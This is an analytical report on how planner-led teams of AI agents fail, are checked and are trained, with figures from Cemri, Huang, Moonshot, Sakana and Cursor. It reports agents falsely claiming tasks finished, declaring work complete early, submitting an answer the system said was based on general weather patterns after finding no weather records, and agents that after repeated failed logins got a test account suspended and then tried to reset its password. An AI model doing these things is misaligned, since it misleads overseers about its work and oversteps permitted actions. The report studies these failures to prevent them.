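| Group | What the agent does | Share | How a planner could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% | Leaves the requirement out of the brief |
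| | Acts outside its role | 1.5% | Draws no clear line between two workers |
| | Repeats finished steps | 15.7% | Loses track of what is done |
| | Loses part of the earlier conversation | 2.8% | Replaces a worker without passing on its results |
| | Doesn't know when to stop | 12.4% | Gives no stopping condition |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Restarts the conversation for no reason | 2.2% | Unlikely |
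| | Doesn't ask about something unclear | 6.8% | Guesses what the user wants |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% | Doesn't explain the purpose |
| | Withholds useful information | 0.8% | Doesn't pass on a worker's finding |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Collects a report and doesn't use it |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Unlikely |
| Verification (24%) | Ends the work too early | 6.2% | Accepts an unfinished piece |
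| | Checks nothing, or only part | 8.2% | Plans no check of the joined result |
| | Checks wrongly | 9.1% | Gives the checker the wrong criteria |

In a planner-led team, the planner normally decides whether to repeat a step, when to stop and what to check. Repeated steps, missing stopping conditions, early endings and missing checks together make up 42.5% of the failures. That is a rough guide to the share of failures a better planner could influence, but it doesn't show how often planners were at fault, because several of the seven systems follow a sequence that their developers fixed in advance. In those systems, the developers are responsible for these mistakes.

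The share for withheld information may be too low, because annotators can easily miss a fact that no agent mentions. Anthropic's experiments with facts known to only one agent suggest that withholding can be common when the outcome depends on those facts.

Cemri and colleagues also tried two fixes for ChatDev. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and checking the program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6. The test contained only a few dozen small programs, so each gain comes from a handful of programs.

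### Do newer models fail in the same ways?

Researchers at IBM and UC Berkeley looked for the fourteen failure types in 310 traces of agents diagnosing faults in computer systems. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.6 failure types per trace and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 5.3. Gemini, the stronger model, tended to fail at one point, while an early mistake by GPT-OSS-120B often led to several more. In the Berkeley team's account, Cemri, Pan and Stoica class not knowing when to stop as a fatal failure and some other types as harmless.

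Wrong checks were the best predictor of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compares how often they appeared in failed and successful traces:

| Model | Failed traces | Successful traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Part of this gap comes from the definition, because an agent that confidently submits a wrong diagnosis almost always counts as having checked it badly. The study also tested only single agents, so it extends the taxonomy to newer models but not to newer teams.

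*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) comes closer to a team, since one agent can consult a stronger model. It reports that failed checks remained common on software bugs, and that agents often ignored advice when they didn't choose when to receive it. A planner therefore can't assume that a worker has acted on a correction just because it received one.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) puts 63% of the failures it collected from GitHub into types missing from Cemri and colleagues' list of fourteen. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) derives a separate list for each system. The main failures it found for a team of agents in programming contests were choosing the wrong kind of algorithm, running out of budget and getting stuck. A developer with a few dozen failed traces should probably read them before adopting an existing list.

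### When trying again is worthwhile

Luan and colleagues tested several responses to failure. They started with 536 failed runs by Magentic-One, AG2 and another agent framework, CrewAI, and had people mark where each run had gone wrong.

| Response | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole job again | 3 | 6.9% |
| Show the team its failed answer and run again | 3 | 4.3% |
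| Have a critic review the answer and run again | 3 | 3.7% |
| Resume from a randomly chosen step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Resume from a suspicious step with a specific correction | 1 | 20.1% |

Software rules and a language model searched for a suspicious step by checking for broken constraints, repeated actions, unresolved errors, and actions that didn't match the plan or the outcome. The system then restored everything before that step and told the agent what to correct, such as replacing a repeated action with one that would make progress.

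The specific correction repaired nearly three times as many failures as three complete reruns, though it left four out of five unrepaired. The experiment changed both the choice of step and the instruction, so either could have caused the gain. It also included only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt a run that was going well.

Running a job again can also lose a correct answer. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. Nor does a successful rerun prove that the fault has been fixed. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. No run found the weather records, but in one rerun the system answered 30%, based by its own account on general weather patterns, and the grader accepted it.

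A simple calculation shows why repeated retries soon stop paying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker completes half of its sub-tasks 80% of the time and can never complete the other half. After one failure, the chance that the sub-task is a feasible one is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5} \approx 17\%$$

so the next attempt has only a 13% chance of success. After two failures it has about 3%. Each failure is evidence that the worker can't do the job as it stands.

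### What to change after a failure

A planner should retry a failed task if the cause was temporary, such as a busy web server, or if the worker usually succeeds at this kind of task, but only if the action is safe to repeat. While Microsoft was developing Magentic-One, a wrong setting stopped the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then they tried to reset its password.

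If a second attempt fails in the same way, the planner needs to change something. The way the work failed suggests what:

- Reassign the sub-task if the worker lacks a tool or skill that another has. If its context has filled up with failed attempts, a fresh copy of the same model may be enough.
- Rewrite the brief if the worker did something sensible that nobody wanted, or if two workers misread the same instruction.
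- Split the sub-task further if the worker makes progress but runs out of time or room, or if a different part fails on each attempt.
- Rerun an earlier sub-task if the worker used its input correctly but the input was wrong.
- Replan the whole job if a finding contradicts something that several sub-tasks assume, if two sub-tasks can't both succeed, or if each repair breaks another piece.
- Stop and ask a person if the work needs permission that the planner doesn't have, if the next step is irreversible and might be wrong, or if the new plan would only repeat the old one.

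These rules fit the evidence, but the experiments here didn't test them as a set.

In the invented payment job, suppose the refunds worker discovers that the new library can't refund purchases made through the old one. Retrying or assigning a new worker won't help, because the plan assumed that the shop could remove the old library completely. The planner has to change the shared interface so that old refunds still go through the old library. It should also pause joint testing and tell the accounting worker. The checkout worker can probably continue, so the planner doesn't need to discard all the pieces.

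Finding the cause of a failure is often the hard part. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators familiar with agent systems tried to identify the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it began. Agreement between their first judgements was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect. If people with the complete record disagree this often, a planner that sees only its workers' summaries will sometimes blame the wrong worker. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests tracing a persistent failure back to the earliest cause that the evidence supports. This at least keeps the planner from repairing the last piece of work just because the error appeared there.

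### Tests, reports and separate checkers

A worker's report that it has finished a task is weak evidence that it has. Microsoft gives the example of a travel agent that tells a customer it has added a request for a quiet room. The conversation looks successful, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty, which only a check of the booking itself would reveal.

Written claims can mislead other agents as well. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, added a comment to faulty code saying that somebody had corrected the bug. All six teams they studied could be misled by such comments. In one example, a team noticed the error when the code had no comment but accepted the code when the comment was included. These teams ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and current models are probably harder to fool. A checker should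 still examine the work before reading what the worker wrote about it.

A planner can usually get better evidence by running tests itself. But if the same worker wrote the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. In the payment job, the refunds worker's tests wouldn't catch the mix-up between cents and euros. The planner needs at least one test that starts in another module, such as buying something for €20 through checkout and then refunding it.

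A separate checker helps only if it checks the right thing. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program that passed because the checker checked whether the code compiled, not whether the game followed the rules.

The results of experiments on separate checkers seem to conflict. In a three-agent programming team tested by Huang and colleagues, one agent's deliberate errors lowered the team's score from 76.2 to 43.3. The researchers told the agents to challenge each other's work and added an inspector that read and corrected every message. Together, these measures brought the score back to 75.0. By contrast, Luan and colleagues' critic repaired only 3.7% of failures.

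The difference probably comes from what each checker could see. The inspector read short Python functions as they passed between agents, and most of the faults had just been added. The critic saw the final answer to a long web task, many steps after the missing facts or wrong clicks. This favours several small checks where workers hand over their results. But every message doesn't have to pass through one agent, and Cursor abandoned a separate integrator in its large programming team because it became a bottleneck.

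### Agreeing on the checks before work starts

A planner that decides what counts as success only after seeing the result may accept whatever the worker produced. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) avoids this by writing the checks together with the plan. Its planner splits a job into a dependency graph and creates a worker for each sub-task. Each worker gets a contract that states what it will receive, what it must return and how its output will be judged.

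The system checks each worker before giving it any real work. Software confirms that the worker's code is well formed and can start, and a language model simulates how the worker would handle some typical inputs. During the job, a verifier compares every output with its criteria before any other worker can use it. When an output fails, the system sorts the error into one of three kinds:

| Kind of error | Where it began | Response |
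|---|---|---|
| Local | The worker had good input and made a mistake | The same worker tries again with feedback |
| Upstream | An earlier worker supplied something wrong | The earlier worker runs again, then this one |
| Structural | The split or a contract is wrong | The planner rebuilds that part of the graph |

One of their examples is a function that must report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. One worker analyses the requirements, another plans the method, another writes the code and the last checks it. Suppose the code wrongly accepts a pair exactly the threshold apart. If the analyst specified that the distance must be smaller than the threshold, the error is local to the coding step and the programmer tries again. If the analyst missed this, the error is upstream, in the analysis, and asking the programmer to try again would probably produce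 the same code.

Xu and Tai compared their system, Meta-Agent, with AFlow, which also designs agent workflows automatically. On six benchmarks with GPT-4o mini, Meta-Agent averaged 82.7 and AFlow 80.3. Nearly the whole lead came from competition mathematics, where Meta-Agent scored 69.6 and AFlow 56.2. On the other five benchmarks, they averaged 85.3 and 85.1. Each score comes from a single run, and the AFlow scores come from its own paper, so the small differences mean little. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Meta-Agent's average rose to 87.9.

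The results with parts of the system removed are more informative. On DROP, which asks questions that require calculating with facts from a text, removing verification lowered the score from 82.7 to 75.6, while removing planning lowered it only to 79.2. GPT-4o mini by itself, told to reason step by step, scored 78.5, so on this benchmark at least, the team was worth using only with verification. But Xu and Tai removed verification as a whole, so the result doesn't show how often the system identified the right kind of error.

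Some checks don't need a language model. *Maat* (2026) uses ordinary software at each handover to confirm that required fields are present and that names and other details still match earlier ones. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time. In the payment job, such a check could require a unit with every amount, which would expose the mix-up between cents and euros, but it wouldn't show whether the shop should have given the refund.

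### When the plan itself is wrong

Comparing each worker's output with its brief usually reveals a mistake in one piece, but it can miss a mistake in the plan. Suppose the planner of the payment job overlooked gift cards, which also use the old library. All four workers could convert their modules correctly, and joint testing could pass because no test covers buying a gift card. Customers would then find the fault after the switch.

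Checking the workers more carefully doesn't solve this. If the plan is wrong with probability $q$, and each of $n$ workers independently makes a mistake with probability $r$, the chance that everything is right is

$$(1-q)(1-r)^n$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the plan has a 10% chance of being wrong and each of six workers has an independent 5% chance of making an error. The chance that the final result is correct is then 66%. Catching and fixing every worker error would raise it only to 90%, because the plan could still be wrong. Raising it further requires checking the plan against the original request, as AOP's detector does before work begins. The final checker should also receive the user's request, not just the planner's version of it.

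This is one way a planner can be a single point of failure. It can also crash or run out of context, which leaves the workers without a planner to report to. A ledger saved outside the planner's context window lets a replacement continue from the last recorded state, but if the ledger contains a bad plan, the replacement will continue that too.

### Teams with a deliberately faulty agent

Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty in each of six teams and measured how much the team's results worsened. In some runs they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes. In others they corrupted its messages directly, by default a fifth of the lines or sentences. The tasks covered programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts.

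| Arrangement | Teams tested | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, in which each agent passes work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7% |
| Equals | Camel, SPP | 10.5% |
| One agent above several others | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5% |

Huang and colleagues' results may not show that planners protect a team from bad workers, because the leading agent in their most resilient teams did a different job from most planners. In MAD, two agents debate the same question and a judge decides, so the judge can compare a faulty answer with another one. A planner that gives each worker a different piece of the task has no second answer to compare. Huang and colleagues also tested only two teams of each kind, so differences in the teams' prompts could explain part of the result. Kim and colleagues' finding that errors caused the least extra work in planner-led teams also suggests that planners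 offer some protection.

In those tests, the faulty agent was always a worker. In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues made the instructing agent faulty instead. On 164 programming problems, Camel scored 25.3% with a faulty instructor and 29.3% with a faulty assistant. MetaGPT scored 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty programmer. Each difference is only seven or eight problems, so neither is strong evidence alone, but both fit the expectation that a bad planner does more damage than a bad worker. Camel's assistant rarely recognised harmful instructions because its role was to follow them.

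A planner could give the same critical piece of work to two workers, since this kind of duplication seems to have protected the resilient teams. The shared payment interface would be a good candidate because all four modules depend on it. A second worker would add two hours of work but hardly delay the job, since the two can work in parallel. A mistake in the brief would still affect both workers, so at least one should start from the user's request instead.

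### Symptoms of a bad split

| Symptom | Likely cause in the split | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two workers return the same work | Their sub-tasks overlap | Merge the sub-tasks, or give the common part to one worker |
| Every piece passes its tests, but the joined result fails | The pieces depend on a decision that nobody settled | Settle it in one place and test across the boundary |
| A worker keeps needing another's unfinished results | The dependency graph lacks an arrow, or the boundary is false | Change the order, or give both pieces to one worker |
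| One worker makes steady progress but finishes far behind the others | Its piece is too large | Divide it where only one result has to cross |
| Workers spend longer reading briefs and reporting than working | The pieces are too small | Combine neighbouring pieces |
| Different workers fail in the same way | The sub-task is impossible, or its input is wrong | Check the input and tools, then rewrite or replan |
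| Two workers undo each other's changes | Both own the same file, or their goals conflict | Give the file one owner and remove the conflict |
| All the briefs are complete, but the user's request isn't | The split left out a requirement | Compare the plan with the request and add what is missing |
| Several workers report the same surprise | The plan rests on a false assumption | Pause the affected pieces and replan them |
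| Repairing one piece keeps breaking another | The split cuts through closely connected work | Rejoin the pieces under one worker |

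## Training a model to plan for other agents

Developers usually respond to bad splits by adding rules to the planner's prompt, as Anthropic did when its research system started 50 workers for simple questions. But rules only cover problems that somebody has noticed. The model may also have had little practice at planning, since companies have mostly trained language models to do tasks themselves. A model can't learn from its bad briefs unless it gets feedback on the work they led to.

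*LAGO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of planner can matter. It tested teams on 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as every worker. A single DeepSeek agent solved 34% of the tasks. A team with DeepSeek as planner solved 50%, but a team with the smaller Qwen3-30B as planner solved only 34%, no more than the single agent. But DeepSeek is the stronger model in general, so this doesn't show that training Qwen to plan would close the gap.

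### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argued that companies would soon replace elaborate planner prompts with training. As jobs get longer, parallel work saves more time, and a team with separate contexts can use more tokens than one agent can handle well. But agents that edit the same files have to coordinate, and developers were managing this coordination by fixing the workers' roles, and even their number, in the prompt. Epoch AI expected training to make such rules unnecessary, as it had with "let's think step by step", a phrase people added to prompts until companies trained models to reason without it.

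Epoch AI's essay considers two objections to using teams of agents. The first is that teams cost more, but Epoch AI thought that valuable work such as programming would justify the expense. The second is that teams gain little on jobs whose pieces need a lot of shared context. Epoch AI believed that most economically important jobs don't need so much, though it called the true share an open problem. Teams have had mixed results on coding benchmarks, so programming is a doubtful example.

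Epoch AI wrote in August 2025 that it wouldn't be surprised if, within a year or two, leading companies announced models trained to coordinate. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described such training in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report on the model of that name. In July 2026 OpenAI broadly released GPT-5.6 with an "ultra" mode that delegates work, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI lists this ability among the features it trained into the model "end-to-end", but that wording leaves open how much of the skill comes from training and how much from the surrounding software.

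The forecast that written rules would fade has been less accurate. In October 2026 the instructions for Claude Code still included advice on when the planner should start a worker. Even Moonshot's showcase for K2.5 relied on such a rule. The model had to analyse 24 hours of video game footage in 32 files, and it started one worker per file. Its recorded reasoning refers to a file containing an instruction to use parallel workers for videos of 25 megabytes or more.

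### Credit assignment with two workers

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and making the choices that led to high scores more likely. The main difficulty for a team of agents is credit assignment, or working out which choices led to the score.

A planner might have two workers, one converting a shop's checkout and the other converting its refunds. The final test is a €20 purchase followed by a refund. The planner gets a reward of 1 if the right amount comes back and 0 if it doesn't.

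| What happened | Reward | What the planner should learn |
|---|---|---|
| The split gave nobody the job of choosing between cents and euros | 0 | Settle shared decisions before splitting |
| The planner chose cents but told only the checkout worker | 0 | Put shared decisions in both briefs |
| Both briefs specified cents, but the refunds worker used euros | 0 | The split and briefs were fine |
| The refunds brief left out the unit, but the worker guessed correctly | 1 | The brief was bad despite the success |

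The planner receives the same reward in the first three cases, so it can't distinguish between them. Training discourages a good plan in the third case and encourages a bad brief in the fourth.

The workers' luck evens out over many attempts, but this can take a long time. In an invented example, the checkout worker succeeds 70% of the time, and the refunds worker succeeds 70% of the time with a clear brief and 50% with a vague one. If their mistakes are independent, the team succeeds 49% of the time with the clear brief and 35% with the vague one. That gap reaches twice its standard error after about 100 attempts with each brief. Scoring the refunds module separately would take fewer than half as many attempts, because the checkout worker's luck would no longer affect the score.

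Training the workers at the same time as the planner makes the problem harder because the workers keep changing. A brief that suited a worker before an update may not suit it afterward.

### How Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to plan

Moonshot's method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning, trains only the planner. The workers are frozen copies of the model from earlier in its training, and the planner receives their outputs as it would web search results. Moonshot started with small workers to save computing power and later switched to larger ones.

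The planner has the ordinary tools for searching, browsing and running code, plus two for delegation. One creates a worker with a name and a description of its role. The other gives a named worker a task, and the planner can start several tasks at once. The model attempts each training problem several times, and the update makes the choices from attempts that scored above the average more likely.

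The reward for an attempt has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

- $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result.
- $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the planner for starting workers. Without it, the planner tends to do everything itself, because early attempts at delegation often go badly. Moonshot calls this "serial collapse".
- $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards sub-tasks that workers complete. It counters the opposite fault, in which a planner collects the second reward by starting many workers with nothing sensible to do.

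The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training. According to Kimi's website, this encourages parallel work early and then shifts the focus to success at the task. By the end, a planner gains nothing from starting a worker unless the worker improves the result or saves time.

Moonshot measures time in "critical steps", which apply the idea of a critical path to a planner's rounds of delegation. In round $t$, the planner takes $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ steps, usually one, and worker $i$ takes $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$. Only the slowest worker in each round counts:

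$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

For example, a planner might use one step to start three workers and another to write the answer, while the workers take 20, 30 and 40 steps. The job takes 92 steps in total but only 42 critical steps. Dividing the workers' 90 steps evenly would reduce the critical steps to 32. Training limits the number of critical steps, so a planner that balances the work can get more done.

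These measures are better at preventing serial collapse than at preventing needless splitting. If a fourth worker spent 10 steps repeating another worker's search, the example would still take 42 critical steps, so the wasted work wouldn't be penalized. The finish reward wouldn't discourage it either, since a pointless sub-task can be easy to complete. None of the three reward terms penalizes token use. Moonshot used a separate reward for economy elsewhere in K2.5's training, but doesn't mention it in its description of the planner's reward.

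The training problems also favour delegation. Moonshot wrote them to be difficult for one agent to finish within the step limits, with many sources to search, long documents to read or many files to download. The prompts never tell the model to work in parallel. Training on these problems gives the planner good practice at dividing broad jobs, but less at recognising jobs it should leave whole, like the Minecraft recipes.

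### How much of Kimi's gain came from planning

Moonshot compared the swarm, its name for the planner-led team, with K2.5 working alone:

| Benchmark | One agent | One agent that clears its context | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (obscure facts on the web) | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (gathering many facts from many sources) | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

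The swarm's reported gain of 17.8 points on BrowseComp depends heavily on which single agent it is compared with. The gain is measured against an agent that automatically failed any question on which it filled its context window of about 256,000 tokens. A second agent discarded its history when it reached a token limit and then continued. This crude fix raised the single-agent score by 14.3 points, leaving the swarm 3.5 points ahead. Each score comes from one run. Most of the swarm's advantage on this benchmark therefore seems to come from not running out of context.

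Some of the rest may come from extra computation. On BrowseComp, the planner could take up to 15 steps and each worker up to 100, so ten workers could take 1,000 in total. Moonshot compares the swarm with the context-clearing agent by critical steps rather than total tokens, and critical steps leave out every worker except the slowest.

Another possible explanation is that the test tasks were familiar. Moonshot's own benchmark covers broad web searches, bulk downloads, reading more than 100 documents and writing very long texts, and the first three closely resemble the training problems. There is also no comparison of the same model with the same delegation tools before and after it learned to plan, which would best isolate the effect of training. Moonshot shows accuracy and parallel work rising together during training, which suggests that the planner learned something, at least on those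 tasks.

The time savings are more convincing. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its advantage grew as the target score rose from 30% to 70%. Broad searches are close to an ideal case for parallel work, though, because the pieces hardly depend on each other.

*SwarmBench* (2026) tested planners from several companies and separately measured how many workers ran at once and how much time this saved compared with running them one after another. K2.5 had the most workers running at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Some of K2.5's workers were probably waiting or repeating work, as one would expect when the reward doesn't penalize extra workers.

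Moonshot has since made its teams larger. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists up to 100 workers and 1,500 steps for K2.5, the only industrial system it found whose makers openly described training the planner. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* lists up to 300 workers and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6, which uses the same training method. These higher limits don't show that the plans are better. Moonshot's July 2026 model, described in *Kimi K3* (2026), has a context window of a million tokens. If one agent can use that much text well, it will run out of room less often, and the swarm may lose part of its advantage.

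### Learning whom to call and what to tell them

K2.5 delegates to copies of itself, whereas Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues trained a planner to choose among different models in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025). Their planner, the Conductor, was built at the Japanese company Sakana AI and has only 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its workers included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several smaller open models.

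The Conductor writes its whole plan at once, as three lists of up to five entries. For each step, the lists give the worker, its instructions, and which earlier answers it may read. For one programming problem, the Conductor assigned one model to find an efficient method and a second to read that answer and write the code. The steps run in order, so the plan is meant to improve the answer rather than produce it faster.

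The reward is simpler than Moonshot's. A plan that software can't read scores 0, a readable plan with a wrong final answer scores 0.5, and one with a right answer scores 1. As with K2.5, training favours plans that score above average and leaves the workers unchanged, but individual steps get no score. The lack of step scores seems manageable because the plans are short, and 200 rounds of training on 960 problems were enough.

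Across seven benchmarks, the Conductor averaged 77.3 and GPT-5, the best single model, averaged 74.8. Different models were best on different benchmarks, and using the best worker model for each would have averaged 75.8. Over a third of the Conductor's 2.5-point lead could therefore come from choosing the right model for each benchmark.

The lead also depends on how long the models can reason. On three benchmarks that weren't part of its training, the Conductor beat the best worker for each by an average of 9.4 points in a controlled set-up that limited reasoning and where all scores were lower. Without that limit, the lead was 1.9 points. This suggests that making several calls partly compensates for the limits on a single call. But extra calls can't fully explain the lead, because on tests similar to its training problems, the Conductor also beat single models that could revise their answers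 up to five times, although it used only three steps on average.

Training on similar problems probably isn't the main cause either. The Conductor was trained on mathematics, general knowledge, real-world reasoning and programming. Its lead over the best worker was at least as large on graduate-level science questions, which weren't part of its training, as on any of the tests that resembled its training problems. But all seven benchmarks have short answers that software can check, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would plan a job that takes days.

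Nielsen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter version. It learned to pick the same workers in the same proportions as the larger model, but it did worse on programming problems. They attribute the difference to the larger model's better instructions. If they are right, choosing workers is easier to learn than writing good instructions, and a more capable planner helps more with the instructions. However, the smaller model could match the proportions and still send the wrong questions to each worker, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two skills.

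Dang, Qian and colleagues trained a planner they called a puppeteer. It chooses the next agent after each step instead of writing the whole sequence beforehand, so it can respond to a bad intermediate answer. The basic Conductor can't do this, but Nielsen and colleagues tested a version that could call itself once more to revise its plan. This slightly raised the average on the three benchmarks it wasn't trained on, from 61.9 to 63.0, but used up to twice as many calls.

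### Improving written instructions

Training a large model is expensive, and customers of a closed model usually can't change its weights. *Skill-MAS* keeps the model fixed and improves a document that tells it how to plan. The document has three parts, which cover splitting the job, describing the workers, and arranging the order of their work. Each round of improvement has four steps:

1. The planner attempts every practice task five times with the current document.
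2. Software picks out the tasks with low average scores and large differences between attempts.
3. A language model compares the better and worse attempts at each of these tasks, finds where they diverged, and suggests a change to the responsible part of the document.
4. It looks for faults that recur across tasks, removes advice that didn't help, and rewrites the document in general terms.

After the last round, the system keeps whichever version did best on the practice tasks. This method also helps assign credit, because a reader who compares five complete records can sometimes tell whether a bad split or a careless worker caused a reward of 0. In one series of rewrites for web research, early changes to the document added advice on which parts of a question to search for first. Later versions let workers return partial evidence instead of only a pass or fail, and added an instruction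 for the planner to rerun a piece when the joined result lacked evidence.

With Gemini 3.1 Flash, the average score on four benchmarks rose from 21.7 with the original document to 29.5 with the improved one, and the cost of running the tests rose by 7%. With GPT-5.4 Nano, the score rose from 19.6 to 27.6 and the cost by 23%. These cost increases are small, so extra computation during the tests probably explains little of the gain. They exclude the cost of improving the document, which requires many practice runs.

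The tests of transfer show how much depends on practising similar tasks. They used two models and two kinds of task, web research and everyday errands with software tools. Each row below averages four results:

| Where the improved document came from | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Same model, same kind of task | 8.5 |
| Different model, same kind of task | 6.4 |
| Same model, different kind of task | 5.5 |
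| Different model and different kind of task | 2.5 |

Some of the advice seems useful in general, but much of the gain is specific to the model or the task. Judging by the scores, the test sets probably had fewer than 200 tasks, so the gains in the last row may be luck.

The method also needs practice tasks with known answers, which it uses to choose the tasks to focus on. When the researchers removed that selection, GPT-5.4 Nano's score on web research fell from 27.4 to 22.0, not far above its starting score of 19.6. A software team could probably collect these practice tasks for routine bug fixes, but it would struggle to do so for a one-off job like replacing its payment library.

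### Building a library of workers

Wu and colleagues' system, LAGO, saves successful workers instead of planning advice. Each entry in its library records a worker's role, tools and limits, when it should stop, and how to check its result. For a new sub-task, the planner looks for a suitable entry and creates a new worker if it finds none. LAGO saves the new worker only if its result passes the check and the worker differs enough from existing entries. It also merges near-duplicates and removes workers that are rarely useful.

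LAGO solved 60.3% of 150 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With the same model, Terminus 2, a command-line agent, solved 57.3%, and a very simple single agent solved 49.3%. Each figure is uncertain by about eight points, so the three-point lead over Terminus 2 is too small to show that LAGO is better. Wu and colleagues also didn't match the systems' computing budgets. Both competitors have scored about 60% to 62% elsewhere with this model and a 200,000-token context window, so a larger window might have raised their scores as much as the planner and library raised LAGO's.

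Removing parts of LAGO gives only a rough idea of what each contributes. The full system solved 30 of 50 tasks. It solved 26 without splitting the job, 24 without the library, and 28 when the researchers shuffled the contents of the workers it reused. If the library helped because of the knowledge saved in it, shuffling that knowledge should have hurt nearly as much as removing the library. But each result is uncertain by about 14 percentage points, so all these differences could be due to chance.

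In another run on the 150 tasks, LAGO reused workers from its library 276 times and created 51 new ones. It began that run with 123 workers from earlier tasks, so it had prior experience, though not with the same bugs. The high rate of reuse doesn't show that old workers did better than new ones would have.

Wu and colleagues then tried to improve the Qwen planner that had not improved results on SWE-bench Pro. They trained it to imitate plans from successful runs. This avoids reinforcement learning, but the planner may also learn to copy bad briefs that happened to work. With the same DeepSeek workers, its score rose from 34% to 40%. The trained planner solved five tasks that the original had failed and failed two that the original had solved. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time. On web research, both versions scored 32%.

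Most of the new successes came where the original planner had left out a test or had put separate problems into one sub-task. The new failures came from sub-tasks so narrow that the worker missed unusual cases a broader brief would have covered.

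## Planner-led and self-organised teams in large projects

Benchmark and training tasks usually end within hours, but a few projects have kept dozens or thousands of agents at work for days or weeks. The companies behind them drew conflicting lessons. Cursor gave up on a team of equals and credits planners with most of its later progress. At Anthropic, Carlini's agents built a working compiler without a planner, and in a separate experiment there, appointing a leader made little difference.

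### Cursor's team of equals

Cursor's web browser, FastRender, began in late 2025 as a side project of its engineer Wilson Lin. According to Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, the second of Cursor's two posts about the project, a single agent running Opus 4.5 first wrote a detailed plan, and Lin kept telling it to continue. It lost track of its work and often stopped to claim success when the work was far from finished. Lin then had it write a dependency graph and manually started an agent for each piece. This was faster, but the results were hardly better because the agents couldn't communicate or give feedback on the project as a whole.

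The next design was a team of equals. Cursor's first post, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, explains that planning ahead seemed too rigid when it wasn't obvious at the start how best to divide the project. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, using a lock to prevent clashes. Agents kept the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without taking it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents achieved only about as much as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for it.

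Cursor then removed the lock and rejected out-of-date changes instead. This was simpler and sturdier, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a whole feature, and work continued for long periods without progress.

The waiting was a fault of this particular lock, which every agent needed before it could claim anything. Agents also avoided hard tasks, which is better evidence against a team of equals because it continued after Cursor removed the lock. But Cursor published no measurements of this avoidance, and the prompts and models were changing during the same months.

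### From one planner to a tree of planners

Cursor next separated the roles. A planner set out the approach and the intended results. An executor started the workers and had sole responsibility for carrying out the plan. When the executor finished, an independent judge decided whether to run another cycle.

This solved many of the coordination problems, but each cycle lasted until its slowest worker finished. The team also couldn't change direction mid-cycle, so some agents kept doing work the project no longer needed.

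The next version dropped the separate planner and the judge. One agent explored the code, planned, launched workers, reviewed and merged their changes, and decided when the job was done. It could revise its plan at any time, but it began to pause at random, stop launching workers, do their work itself and declare the job complete too early. Lin concluded that the agent had too many duties at once.

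In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. When part of the project is large enough, the root planner starts a sub-planner with full responsibility for that part, and the sub-planner can start its own sub-planners. Each worker has its own copy of the code and communicates with no one while it works. When it finishes, it sends its planner one report covering what it did, its findings, its doubts and any departures from the task. A planner that thought it had finished can therefore learn of a problem and issue new tasks.

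The first post describes a judge alongside planners and sub-planners, but in the second the judge is gone before the final design. It is therefore hard to know which arrangement produced most of the browser.

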